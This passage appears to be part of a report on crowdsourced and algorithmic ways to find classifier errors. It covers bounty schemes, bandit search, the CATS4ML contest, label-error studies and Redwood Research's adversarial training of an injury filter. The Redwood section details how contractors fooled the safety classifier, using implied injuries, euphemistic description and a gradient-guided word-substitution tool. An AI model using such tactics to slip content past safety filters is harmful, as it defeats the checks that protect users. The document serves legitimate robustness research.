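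The comparison of error rates depends on how the owner samples the pages. Including more pages from the middle bands would raise both the 9% and the 16%, but the extra errors would all be doubtful cases. The difference in severity is therefore more informative than the difference in rates.

The trial had no group of workers who searched for hateful pages without seeing the classifier's verdicts, so it can't show how much of the result came from the feedback and bonuses rather than from having people search at all. Ipeirotis's account of guided search going stale is a reason to think the incentive mattered, but it comes from practice, not a controlled comparison.

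The workers had no special training. Ipeirotis told the NYU Center for Data Science that for a later system, which detects misconduct at financial institutions, the developers turned to teams of independent financial analysts. The data already included past cases, so the analysts had to come up with kinds of misconduct that nobody had caught yet.

### Testing whether the errors form a pattern

Attenberg and colleagues tested whether the errors found through the bounty had anything in common, since unrelated errors would be little help in predicting the classifier's next mistake. They trained a new model on these errors to separate the misses from the false alarms. If the errors were unrelated, a model trained on some of them would do badly on the rest. The model did well in cross-validation, and better than one built the same way from the stratified sample.

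The team then tested each model on the other's pages, and both did poorly. Labelling and the bounty had apparently turned up pages from different parts of the web, so an owner who can afford both would learn something from each.

The test supports the claim that the errors were systematic, but it is weaker evidence about how many blind spots they came from. Ipeirotis reported that once workers had found a blind spot, they kept going back to it, and he gave pornography in several languages as an example. Fifty similar pages from one blind spot are easy to learn from, so they would also produce a good cross-validation score.

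According to Ipeirotis, the team could not retrain the existing classifier on the learnable errors without making its performance worse. The immediate benefit was that the firm now knew where the classifier was likely to fail.

Ipeirotis also outlined a three-level bonus to discourage repetition. Workers would earn the most for a confident error the firm did not expect, less for a confident error of a known kind, and least for a page the classifier was already unsure about. Another plan was to search the web for pages similar to each new error, estimate how common they were, and pay more for the common kinds.

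### The price of an error

Attenberg and colleagues report what they offered workers but not what they spent per error. Adding the average bonus to the cost formula for adversarial writing gives a rough estimate. Each submission costs 0.2 cents for the worker plus the cost of one reviewer's judgement. The average bonus is uncertain, but it was at most 50 cents, and at least 12.5 cents if a quarter of the errors earned the full amount.

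The price of a judgement matters a great deal. The table uses Lin and colleagues' 3 cents and two prices from Ipeirotis's talk, both for labelling adult websites. Mechanical Turk workers labelled 2,500 sites an hour for $12, or about half a cent each, and an undergraduate intern labelled 200 an hour for $15, or 7.5 cents each. Student interns did the judging in the published experiment.

| Price of one judgement | Hate speech error, stratified labelling | Hate speech error, bounty | Adult content error, stratified labelling | Adult content error, bounty |
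|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cents | 5 cents | 15–53 cents | 3 cents | 15–53 cents |
| 3 cents | 33 cents | 24–62 cents | 19 cents | 25–63 cents |
| 7.5 cents | 83 cents | 41–79 cents | 47 cents | 43–81 cents |

The estimate leaves out the marketplace's fees, the small bonuses for doubtful pages and the cost of building the system. At 3 cents a judgement, labelling is cheaper for adult content whatever the average bonus was. For hate speech, labelling is cheaper if the average bonus was more than about 21 cents. The bounty compares better with labelling as judgements get more expensive, because it needs fewer of them per error and the bonus stays the same.

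An owner who only wants to find many errors may therefore do better with stratified labelling. The case for the bounty depends on how severe the errors it finds are. At 3 cents a judgement, and with every bonus at the maximum, a severe hate speech error costs about $2.50 through the bounty. Labelling would match that price if about 13% of the errors it found were equally severe. If only 2% were, each severe error would cost about $17.

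The paper does not report that share, or the cost per severe error for either method. It warns that finding one error among the confident verdicts of a capable classifier in production may take millions of samples. The bounty therefore probably has a large advantage for severe errors, but nobody can calculate it from the published results.

### Searching the owner's own data

Lakkaraju and colleagues objected that *Beat the Machine* left people to do all the exploring without help. Their program searches a classifier's confident predictions without needing access to its workings or training data. It starts with the items that the classifier placed in the critical class with a confidence above 0.65, and proceeds as follows.

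1. Sort the items into groups that a short description can cover, such as the presence of certain words. The members of a group should have similar features and similar confidence scores, and should differ from the members of other groups.
2. Get a label for one random item from each group.
3. From then on, choose the group with the highest average reward plus a bonus for lack of experience, as in MB-CB. A confident error earns 1 point, and every label costs up to 0.2 points.
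4. Give less weight to old rewards as a group empties. If the program found an error when a group had 100 unlabelled items, that error counts half as much once only 50 remain.

The last step is needed because every error found leaves one fewer to find. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the program on real pictures, with training data biased as in their black-dog example. It sampled a group of white chihuahuas heavily until none were left, but used few labels on a group of white cats, which the classifier had learned to recognise.

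Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested the method on film-review sentences, subjective and objective sentences, and Amazon reviews. They gave the method enough labels for 20% of the confident items. In the picture test, it did better than sampling at random, choosing the items least like the training data, or choosing the items with the lowest confidence. They measured success by cumulative regret, which is how much less reward a method collects than it would have by always choosing the best group. This measure can be used to rank the methods but can't be converted into a price per error.

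The tests were also much easier than the advertisers' problem. For three of the collections, Lakkaraju and colleagues deliberately removed part of the training data, and for the fourth they trained the classifier on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books. Both steps should make confident errors common enough for the program to find some early and use them to find others. The hate speech filter in the opening example passes about 19,000 of 20,000 pages, and only one of those it passes is a miss. Labelling a fifth of the passed pages would cost $114, and the program would have no earlier find to guide it.

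### Rewarding coverage instead of counts

A program that scores a point for each error is rewarded for returning to weaknesses it has already found, as Ipeirotis's workers were. The striped cats near a cage were an example. Bansal and Weld also objected that an error count doesn't reflect whether the errors show how far a blind spot extends, and that it gives an error among very unusual inputs the same weight as one among common inputs.

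Their alternative gives a set of discovered errors the value

*U* = Σ *c*(*x*) × max sim(*x*, *q*)

The sum covers every item *x* in the pool of confident verdicts, and *c*(*x*) is the classifier's confidence in its verdict on *x*. The similarity function sim ranges from near 0 for very different items to 1 for identical ones. The maximum is the similarity between *x* and the discovered error *q* most similar to it.

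Suppose the pool has 80 nearly identical items around one error and 20 around another, all with a confidence of 0.9. If similarity is 1 within each cluster and 0 between them, the first error found in the large cluster is worth 72 points and the first in the small cluster is worth 18. A second error in the large cluster is worth nothing.

The program chooses the next item to label by multiplying each item's probability of being an error by the value it would add as an error. It first assumes that errors are more likely where the classifier is less confident, then revises its estimate for each cluster as labels come in. Bansal and Weld tested it on their own versions of the same four collections. It scored 24% to 46% higher on the new measure than Lakkaraju and colleagues' method. On average, it achieved 60.9% of the value of a similar search that was given all the errors in advance.

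The older method was not designed to maximise this measure, so its loss is unsurprising. It even did worse than labelling the least confident items first. The result mainly confirms that a search finds what it is rewarded for finding.

Giving more weight to common inputs helps the advertisers by directing the search towards errors that affect many pages, but it also works against them because workers would earn very little for finding an unusual form of hate speech. The measure also counts every confident verdict near an error as covered, even if that verdict is correct, so a high value does not mean that the classifier makes many errors in that area.

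### Asking workers to contradict a rule

Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, combined the two approaches. A program first learns simple rules that roughly predict when the classifier will confidently choose the critical class. For a film-review classifier, one rule could be that a review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive.

A worker then sees the rule and an existing review that fits it. If the review is actually negative, the worker reports it and the search has found a confident error. If the review is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it to make it negative while still fitting the rule, with a line such as "The best thing about this film is that it ends". A worker who can't think of a suitable change may reject the task. The program tracks which rules lead to errors and offers the promising ones more often.

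Vandenhof and Law ran this on Mechanical Turk with film reviews, Amazon food reviews and text messages that might be spam. They scored each method by the number of confident errors it found, minus a fixed penalty for each action by a worker. Their method scored 67.5% higher than Lakkaraju and colleagues' method on the film reviews, 32.1% higher on the food reviews and 68.5% higher on the messages. Existing items and workers' rewrites both supplied a substantial share of the errors. The size of these gains depends on the penalties Vandenhof and Law chose, so the percentages don't measure money saved.

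They also had workers do the same task without a rule, a comparison that *Beat the Machine* lacked. Showing the rules greatly improved the score on the food reviews and the text messages, but not on the film reviews, where the rules described the classifier poorly, with a precision of only 60.7%. Accurate information about a classifier can therefore make people better at fooling it. Choosing the rules at random worked about as well as letting the program choose them, so the rules mattered more than the order in which workers saw them.

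The classifier was a logistic regression model that considered only which words a text contained. A rule about two words can describe such a model fairly well, but it would describe a modern language model much more crudely, because a language model also takes word order and context into account. As in the earlier studies, Vandenhof and Law had removed part of the training data to make sure there were enough errors to find.

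### An open contest with photographs

All these studies treat the true category as something a reviewer can look up. Attenberg and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody would dispute the right answer once they knew it. CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning), a contest that Aroyo and Paritosh announced in 2021, shows how often that assumption can fail.

The contest used Open Images, a public collection of about 9 million photographs. Software had supplied most of the labels, and people had checked only a small portion. Participants looked for photographs that image classifiers would get wrong for any of 23 labels, such as "bird", "muffin" or "nurse". *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* (Paritosh, 2021) presents a test set based on the submissions.

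*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) analysed the outcome. The ten participants submitted 13,683 valid pairs of a photograph and a label, and removing duplicates left 10,668. For each pair, 19 people judged whether the label fitted the photograph. Another 14 people judged each of the 8,326 pairs on which a model had disagreed with the majority or the first group had disagreed among themselves.

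The team called a pair clear if at least 66% of the judgements agreed. By that standard, 38.5% of the pairs were ambiguous. "Bird" was the most popular label, and more than half of its pairs were ambiguous, because people disagreed about whether a painting, a team mascot or a roast chicken counts as a bird. In one case, 92% of American raters said that a drawing showed a bird, while 86% of Indian raters were unsure.

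Of the 6,564 clear pairs, 72.8% fooled at least one of six image classifiers Google developed between 2015 and 2022, and 10.8% fooled all six. In more than half of the pairs that fooled all six, raters blamed a visual resemblance, such as a bat that looks like a bird. They also often blamed an unusual depiction or a misleading background. Unlike an error count, these reasons give a classifier's owner some idea of which photographs to collect next.

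Confirming the labels took about 319,000 judgements. Parrish and colleagues do not give the price, but at 3 cents each the judgements would have cost about $9,600. That is $2 for each clear pair that fooled at least one model and about $13.50 for each that fooled all six, not counting any payment to the people who found the pairs. A firm could use far fewer than 30 judgements per item, which the study collected because it was examining disagreement. But the firm would still have to pay for checking the ambiguous items that people tend to find when they look for a classifier's mistakes.

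The wording of the question may matter as well. The first group of raters had to say whether the label applied to the photograph, and the second whether the classifier's answer was correct. The verdict changed for 35.8% of the pairs that both groups judged, nearly always to or from "ambiguous". Only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no. The two groups were different people, so the wording may not explain the whole change. But reviewers in a bounty scheme decide who gets paid, and asking them for the true category without showing them the classifier's answer is an easy precaution.

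## A timed study of contractors attacking an injury classifier

Unlike the crowd trials, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, timed the people looking for errors. They paid contractors to write texts that would fool a classifier, retrained it on the results, and measured how much longer the retrained version took to fool. They also labelled 100,033 ordinary texts, so a reader can compare the hours of work that each way of finding misses takes. The team was from Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that works on the safety of advanced AI systems.

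### A story filter in which every miss counts

The classifier was part of a system for continuing stories. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction (amateur stories that borrow characters from published ones) and wrote a fourth. The classifier scored the risk that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the score was above the threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, giving up after 100 attempts. In this study, the positives are the sentences that introduce an injury.

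To count as an injury, harm had to happen to a living person or animal and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted, and so did the revelation that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Labellers went by the most natural reading of the text, so an injury could count even if the sentence only implied it.

The team used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for catastrophic behaviour by a future AI system, as Ziegler explained in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an interview on the AXRP podcast. A low average error rate is not enough if a single action could do irreversible damage, so the researchers judged the system both by how good its sentences were and by how close it came to never letting an injury through.

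False alarms mattered much less, because the system could always write another sentence. The team looked for the strictest threshold that barely affected the quality of the stories, and chose to reject any sentence that scored above roughly 0.2%. At that setting, the classifier blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. Yet when raters compared sentences from the filtered and unfiltered systems, they preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The advertisers' filter could not block a quarter of harmless web pages in the same way, because nobody would write replacements for them.

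### Three rounds of attacks

The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each a three-sentence prompt followed by a one-sentence continuation. Only 2.4% of ordinary continuations introduced an injury, so the team used word patterns to find stories with more injuries. One pattern required "sliced" and a weapon such as "sword", but no food word such as "bread". This raised the share of positives to 10%. The classifier was a version of the language model DeBERTa with 304 million parameters, which was small even in 2022.

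The team then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. The approach resembles Emily Dinan and colleagues' earlier work on offensive speech.

| Source of the new snippets | Number used for training | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors writing freely | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases by the language model GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors rewriting with a special tool | 4,904 | 62% |

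In the first round, contractors typed a prompt and a continuation and saw the classifier's score. They could submit the snippet if the score was below 5% and they believed the continuation was injurious. Because they saw the score and not only a verdict, they could tell whether an edit had lowered it.

Writing these snippets was slow, so in the second round the team had GPT-3 paraphrase them. The team discarded the paraphrases that the classifier already caught and sent the rest to human labellers, who found an injury in about one in five. This still produced data much faster, because checking a snippet takes far less time than writing one.

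For the third round, the team built a tool to help contractors edit. They started from an existing injurious snippet and replaced words until its score fell below the threshold, while keeping the injury. When a contractor clicked on a word, a menu listed replacements that were plausible in that position according to a second language model. The menu ranked them by how much each would reduce the classifier's score. For a sword fight with a score of 68%, for example, the options included "katana", "scythe" and "hammer".

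The tool also highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. It found them using the gradient, which measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word. Contractors could ignore both features and edit the text by hand.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied some of the contractors, reports that people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI and a lot of patience did best. Euphemisms and double negatives failed at first. One tactic that worked was to state what a character had to do to avoid an injury, then say only that the character had not done it. In Surge AI's example, Jackie must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out. Another was poetic description, such as describing the blood leaving a man's body as wine-coloured wetness.

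The team kept the training set at 166,210 snippets by removing one ordinary snippet for each new one. They trained the final classifier on 18,910 adversarial snippets and 147,300 ordinary ones. A larger training set therefore can't explain any improvement, whereas it could in the Vidgen project. But Ziegler and colleagues did not compare adversarial writing with standard writing either.

### Too few misses to count

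The team tested all the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary snippets. Two people labelled each snippet, and a more trusted reviewer settled the 391 disagreements, leaving 2,447 positives. The version from after the first round missed three of these, and the other three versions, including the original, missed two each.

These counts are too small to show whether training helped. If training had halved the ordinary miss rate, the team would have needed about 45 misses from the original classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, with a separate sample for each classifier. At two misses per 100,000 snippets, that means labelling more than two million snippets for each classifier.

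The failure rate of the whole system is even harder to estimate. If most continuations of a prompt are injurious, the system has to draw many times, and each draw is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury. The team therefore weighted each test snippet by 1/*a*, where *a* is the share of 100 fresh continuations of the same prompt that the classifier accepted. If it accepted 5 of the 100, the snippet counts 20 times.

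With these weights, the estimated failure rate was 3.0 in 100,000 (95% interval 0 to 7.0) for the original classifier and 2.2 in 100,000 (0 to 5.6) for the final one. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the real uncertainty is probably larger, because their sample may have left out a small number of heavily weighted misses.

### Using time to failure as a measure

Ordinary misses were too rare to give a reliable count, so the team also measured how long people took to cause one. If contractors spend *H* hours attacking a classifier and produce *n* confirmed misses, the average time per miss is *H*/*n*. As long as successes are roughly independent, the relative uncertainty of this average is about 1/√*n*, which is 71% for 2 successes and 5% for 400. Attackers can produce hundreds of misses in a few weeks even when the classifier almost never fails on ordinary text, so the average can still be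 estimated precisely. Contractors submitted 1,584 rewrites in the main timed evaluation, and labellers confirmed 84% of them, or about 1,330, as misses.

For the measure to be fair, each classifier must face attackers of similar skill. The team collected data for 14 days and assigned each contractor a different classifier each day, in random order, without telling them which one it was. The contractors spent about equal time on each classifier. The recorded time included failed attempts, and the clock stopped after five minutes of inactivity. Other contractors then checked whether each rewrite described an injury.

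A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Time per successful attack | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find an example the classifier missed, with or without the tool. The tool cut that time by 35% to 40%, much less than the team had expected from a smaller, informal trial. In that trial, one contractor succeeded every 20 minutes with the tool but only once in 3.5 hours without it. This suggested a tenfold difference, but one success is too few to estimate a rate. Contractors said the work was much more frustrating without the tool.

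A time measured this way depends on the particular attackers and their methods, so it is most useful for comparing versions of one classifier under the same attack. The 44 minutes doesn't estimate how long a determined stranger would need, and it can't be compared with a time from another project.

### Hours per miss

The two routes are comparable only if the classifier uses the same threshold in both. According to the appendix, the main timed evaluation used the final thresholds of 0.17% to 0.21%, the same as the ordinary test, but the interface rescaled the scores so that contractors saw a target of 5%. The smaller experiment without the tool presumably used the final thresholds too. When contractors wrote training examples, the threshold really was 5%, so many of those "misses" would not have passed the much stricter final filter.

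Converting the labelling into hours requires the time per label. Redwood once estimated that finding a miss by random sampling would take 30,000 snippets and cost about $10,000, while 13 minutes of attacking with the tool cost about $8. At the same hourly pay, $10,000 would cover about half a minute per snippet, or 15 seconds for each of two labels.

The test set needed 200,457 labels, including tie-breaks. At 15 seconds each, they took about 835 hours and revealed two misses by the original classifier. Skipping the snippets that the classifier rejected, labelling each of the others once, and getting a second label only for apparent injuries would take about 300 hours. The table's figures for the attacks include the time to check submissions, at two or three labels each, and allow for the 16% that turned out to be harmless.

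| Route | Hours per miss, original classifier | Hours per miss, final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels on every ordinary snippet | 418 | 418 |
| One label on each accepted snippet | about 150 | about 150 |
| Attack without the tool | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Attack with the tool | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Attacking found misses about 200 to 1,800 times as fast as labelling, depending on which rows one compares. The labelling figures are very uncertain because they rest on only two misses. With two observed, the 95% range for the expected count is about 0.24 to 7.2, so full labelling could take anywhere from 115 to 3,400 hours per miss. Even at the low end, attacking is more than 100 times as fast. The figures leave out the time spent building the interface and training the contractors, but that time would have to be enormous to close the gap.

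Labelling had one advantage in this study, which was that the same test set worked for all four classifiers, whereas contractors had to attack each version separately. Ziegler told AXRP that labelling each filtered system's output separately would have taken four times as many labels, and that even the existing ones were "actually kind of expensive".

Nearly all of the saving comes from having people look for misses, since the tool accounts for less than a factor of two. Seeing the classifier's score probably accounts for much of the rest, although no contractors in the study worked without it. On the test set, the original classifier missed about one positive in 1,200. If people who couldn't see the score wrote injury texts as easy to catch as those in the test set, at a minute each, they would need roughly 20 hours per miss. To match the 20 minutes that contractors needed without the tool,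 one in 20 of their texts would have to get past the classifier.

Human writers might well produce more unusual injuries than a story generator, so their miss rate could be higher than one in 1,200, but it would have to be about 60 times higher. The calculation suggests that showing people the score becomes more useful as a classifier improves. Feedback added far less with the much weaker hate speech filter in the opening example.

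### Did the classifier become more robust?

The doubled attack time is evidence that the retrained classifier resisted this kind of attack better. It also caught most of the rewrites that had fooled earlier versions. The rewrites that fooled the final version worked nearly as well on earlier versions. Training had therefore fixed some weaknesses without introducing many new ones.

Ordinary performance did not measurably change. The team also compared the classifiers at thresholds up to 10%, where there are more misses to count, and again saw no meaningful difference. In one respect this is a good result, because snippets of a very different kind had replaced 11% of the ordinary training data and the classifier got no worse. But an owner who bought these examples to reduce ordinary misses would have seen no benefit. The team had also tried active learning, asking people to label snippets on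 which several classifiers disagreed. Ziegler said that this made better use of each label, but the improvement was too small to include in the paper.

It is also unclear how serious the attackers' finds were. They were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the injury, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury doubtful. Early in the third round, labellers judged 40% of submissions injurious and 30% harmless, and were unsure about the other 30%. After the team gave contractors feedback, those figures were 70%, 10% and 20%, but many of the accepted snippets were still borderline. In one successful attack on the final classifier, a woman who has just struggled to slit someone's throat says that a companion "made it look so damned easy yesterday". The new sentence counts as injurious because it implies another victim the day before.

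A miscommunication with the labelling company made this worse. The final evaluation form had no "unsure" option, so labellers had to call doubtful cases either injurious or harmless. Some of the confirmed misses used to calculate the 26-minute figure are therefore cases a careful reader might be unsure about.

The ordinary misses were no clearer. The four classifiers missed four different snippets between them, and the researchers judged only one to be plainly injurious. In another, a character is told that he "didn't look so good" the last time someone saw him, which could mean that he was hurt, ill or drunk. The final classifier caught the plain case, which all the earlier versions had missed, but one snippet is too few to show an improvement. The comparison of hours is fair at least in this respect, since both routes mostly found borderline cases.

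The doubling could understate the improvement, because the successful attacks drifted towards borderline cases. One researcher rated ten rewrites per version, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and found those against the later versions somewhat less blatant. If half of the successful attacks on the original classifier were clear injuries, but only a quarter of those on the final one, the time per clear injury would have risen from 26 minutes to 104, a fourfold increase. Ten subjective ratings per classifier are too few to estimate the actual increase.

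However, the contractors had no reason to look for blatant misses, and Ziegler and colleagues found some when they looked themselves. One continuation took about 40 minutes to produce with the rewriting tool. In it, a man snaps out a jumbled order about patrol vehicles and boats, then his eyes explode and he dies at once. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, well below the threshold.

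A story generator would be very unlikely to write that sentence, and a simple check for strange text might have stopped it. The team had decided not to restrict contractors to plausible sentences, partly because doing so would have slowed them down. The team was also considering a generator that was trying to get something past the filter, which could write strange sentences on purpose. Whether the example matters to the owner of another classifier depends on who produces the inputs. People who want to get hate speech past a filter, for example, can write oddly on purpose.

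### What the team concluded later

In August 2022, Ziegler told AXRP that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for many nines of reliability, but the adversarial training had added none on ordinary text. He said the contractors had relied on a few strategies and that others almost certainly existed. The classifier had improved against the attacks it was trained on, but probably not much against others.

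Soon afterwards, Redwood said its first public announcement had been too positive. The researchers suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the rewritten snippets and flagging them more readily. This would explain why attacks took longer while ordinary performance stayed the same.

A follow-up test supports the same conclusion. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier called more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although labellers had judged most of them injurious. Training had raised their scores enough for a threshold of 0.2% to catch many of them, but an owner using an ordinary threshold might have gained almost nothing from it. The researchers attribute this partly to the model being too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples of injuries. A much larger model might learn more from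 the same number, and it would also misunderstand stories less often.

The team blamed several of its own choices, so it did not regard the project as proof that the method fails. It retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so they could repeat a successful trick for a long time. Frequent retraining on small batches would have made old tricks useless sooner and pushed people to find new ones. The incentive was also wrong, because contractors should have been trying to write the most blatant injury that the classifier would accept. *Beat the Machine* had done something similar by paying more for confident errors, but a classifier's confidence does not measure how clear the case is to a human reader.

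Ziegler also regretted defining injury so broadly. Counting doubtful cases as injuries made sense in training because it taught the classifier to be cautious, but the tests counted them too. Ziegler would have preferred to test only on unmistakable injuries and train on a wider set, leaving a margin of safety between the two. For its next experiments, the team chose simpler tasks in which a short program could decide whether the classifier had failed, so the team could try many kinds of attack without paying anyone to check the results.

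## Studies of human review of classifier mistakes

No short program can reliably decide whether a page is hate speech, so people have to judge whether each apparent miss is real. People who read the confirmed misses may also notice what those misses have in common.

### Label errors that look like classifier errors

Suppose that a person labels a set of pages as hateful or harmless, and the owner lists every page on which the classifier disagrees. On each listed page, either the classifier or the labeller is wrong. Let *e* be the classifier's error rate and *l* the labeller's, and assume that they err independently. The labeller alone is wrong on a share *l*(1 − *e*) of all pages, and the classifier alone on a share *e*(1 − *l*). The share of disagreements that are label errors is therefore

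*l*(1 − *e*) / [*l*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *l*)]

If both error rates are 2%, exactly half of the disagreements are label errors. A majority vote of three labellers is more accurate, because it is wrong only when at least two of them err, which has a probability of 3*l*²(1 − *l*) + *l*³, or about 0.12%. The table gives the share of disagreements that are label errors when each labeller errs 2% of the time.

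| Classifier's error rate | One labeller | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 19% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 54% | 7% |

If a classifier errs on 0.1% of pages and one labeller reviews 100,000 of them, the two disagree on 2,096 pages, and the classifier is wrong on only 98 of those. Unless someone checks the disagreements first, the classifier's owner will mostly be studying the labeller's mistakes.

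Checking therefore takes a larger share of the budget as the classifier improves. When the classifier's error rate is 2%, one label per page is enough for half of the listed errors to be real. When it is 0.1%, slightly fewer than half are real even with three labels per page, and two-thirds of the labelling budget goes to repeat judgements. At 3 cents a label, going from one label per page to three raises the bill for 100,000 pages from $3,000 to $9,000.

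Sending only the disagreements to two more reviewers is much cheaper, adding about $126. If the owner accepts an error only when all three people contradict the classifier, about one false error remains and four of the 98 real ones are wrongly rejected. But reviewers must still check 21 disagreements for each real error, compared with two when the classifier's error rate was 2%.

In the injury study, the labellers disagreed with each other about 200 times for every injury that the original classifier missed.

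### Label errors in well-known test sets

An error rate of 2% is below the average found in a study of widely used datasets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten collections of images, text and audio. A program flagged items whose labels a trained model rated as unlikely. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where they judged a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. The workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, with a range from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches.

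One of the ten was the validation set of ImageNet, 50,000 photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The crowd confirmed errors in 5.8% of the set's labels. Experts then reviewed a sample that included unflagged photographs, found problems with 16% of those, and raised the estimated error rate to nearly 20%. However, more than half of the problems in unflagged photographs were cases where two categories applied. Excluding these cases, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9%.

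Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the photographs showed objects from several categories, and 3.8% showed none. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 of the categories, reports about 40% with objects from several categories and about 5% with none.

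In object detection, annotators draw a box around each object, and their most common error is missing one. If a detector then finds the unmarked object, the test counts it as a false alarm. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four collections and marked 5% to 60% more objects than the original annotators had. The highest figure includes areas that the original annotators had deliberately ignored. Even after the relabelling, expert reviewers found that 4% to 12% of visible objects had no box.

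In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that label errors were concentrated among apparent classifier errors. Judged by the new ImageNet labels, 11.1% of the old labels were wrong. The share rose to 28% among photographs that ResNet-50, an older classifier, appeared to get wrong, and to 61% among those that 66 classifiers all appeared to get wrong. Only 11% of this last group were correctly labelled photographs of a single object that none of the classifiers recognised, which is the kind of photograph that someone building a hard test wants.

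The 28% is lower than it would be if the model's errors were independent of the labellers' errors. ResNet-50 disagreed with the old label on about a quarter of all photographs. If it had disagreed with every wrong label, wrong labels would account for about 44% of its apparent errors. So it must have repeated roughly four in ten of them, presumably because its training pictures contained similar mistakes. An owner who reviews only disagreements will never see these cases. For a hate speech filter, they would include hateful pages that both the labellers and the filter judged harmless.

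Even when a dataset has few wrong labels, they can account for many of the apparent mistakes of very good classifiers. In CIFAR-10, a simpler collection of pictures, only 0.8% of the test labels were wrong. But when Guo kept only the pictures that the most accurate classifiers appeared to get wrong, 13 to 36 were left, and about half of those had wrong labels.

Human checking can remove most of this excess. ImageNet-A is a collection of photographs that fooled classifiers, from which people picked out the clear ones. An annotator relabelled a sample for Guo and found that 10% of the photographs that could be decided had wrong labels, about the same as in ImageNet itself. AdVQA is a set of questions about pictures that had fooled models, and its builders removed questions that annotators judged invalid. Afterwards, 10.5% of its official answers had the support of fewer than half of the annotators,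 compared with 19.2% in an ordinary set. Guo had expected AdVQA to be worse, and suggested the removal of invalid questions as an explanation only after seeing the result.

Strict checking may leave few examples. Of 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, only 444 showed just the labelled category according to both of two separate relabellings. Other classifiers classified 44% of these correctly, compared with 22% of the unchecked photographs, so those that passed were easier but still hard.

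### Crowd votes and expert panels

The experts in Northcutt and colleagues' study spent 67 seconds on each image, while crowd workers spent 5. At least two experts saw each image. They agreed on 77% and settled the rest together. The experts and the crowd each put the share of wrong labels among the flagged images at about 42%, so five quick crowd votes were enough to estimate how many labels were wrong. The crowd votes were less reliable for finding the right label, since experts concluded more often than the crowd did that neither suggested label fitted.

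If each judgement takes 67 seconds, two experts who review every disagreement will spend about 48 minutes per real error when the classifier errs 0.1% of the time, and less than five minutes when it errs 2% of the time.

A panel can find things that a vote would miss. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had five reviewers examine all 676 apparent mistakes that a large image classifier made on part of ImageNet. Although an earlier panel had already corrected many of the labels, the new panel decided that 44% of these mistakes should not count against the classifier, because the prediction was right, the label was faulty or the photograph was unclear.

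For predictions that nobody had reviewed, the panel members first voted separately, then discussed every photograph they disagreed on. Sometimes one member had noticed evidence that the other four had missed, and the discussion changed the verdict. A majority vote would have ignored that evidence. In one case, the panel identified a city from a bridge in the background, then searched for pictures of that city's taxis to confirm that a yellow car was a taxi.

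Experts make mistakes too. *LongBanana* (2026) describes a test of image-generating models with 46,700 checklist labels from experts. When two experts labelled the same item, 9.2% of cases went to adjudication. A random audit of 5,604 final labels corrected 3.34% of them, which implies about 1,560 errors in the full set. The audit and the wider checks that followed changed only 1.3% of all labels, or about 600, so roughly 2% were probably still wrong.

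### When the written policy is at fault

Extra votes correct slips, but they do little about disagreements over what a category covers, where the verdict depends on who is on the panel. If each reviewer has a 2% chance of a slip, a majority of three is wrong 0.12% of the time. But if 40% of reviewers read the policy one way and 60% another, a panel of three will adopt the minority reading 35% of the time, and a panel of eleven will adopt it 25% of the time.

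A hate speech policy might ban abuse of religious groups without mentioning abuse of their leaders. If the filter allows a page that insults a church's clergy, some reviewers will call it a miss and others won't. Retraining can't resolve that disagreement, so the filter's owner has to decide what the policy covers, write it down, and relabel the affected pages.

Volkov and colleagues expected earlier research on ImageNet's faults to be enough for reliable guidelines, but their seven trained annotators kept finding cases that the guidelines did not settle, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The team revised category names and definitions midway and added tags for toys and reflections. It also dropped its rule that annotators should mark every visible object, because the labels depended on how hard each person looked for tiny ones. The annotators then had to recheck finished photographs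 against the final guidelines.

The panel in Vasudevan and colleagues' study had a similar problem with categories such as "bake shop", which in practice included any baked goods. The panel relied more on the photographs already in a category than on the category's dictionary definition. This kept its verdicts consistent with the existing labels, but it also preserved any odd choices the original labellers made.

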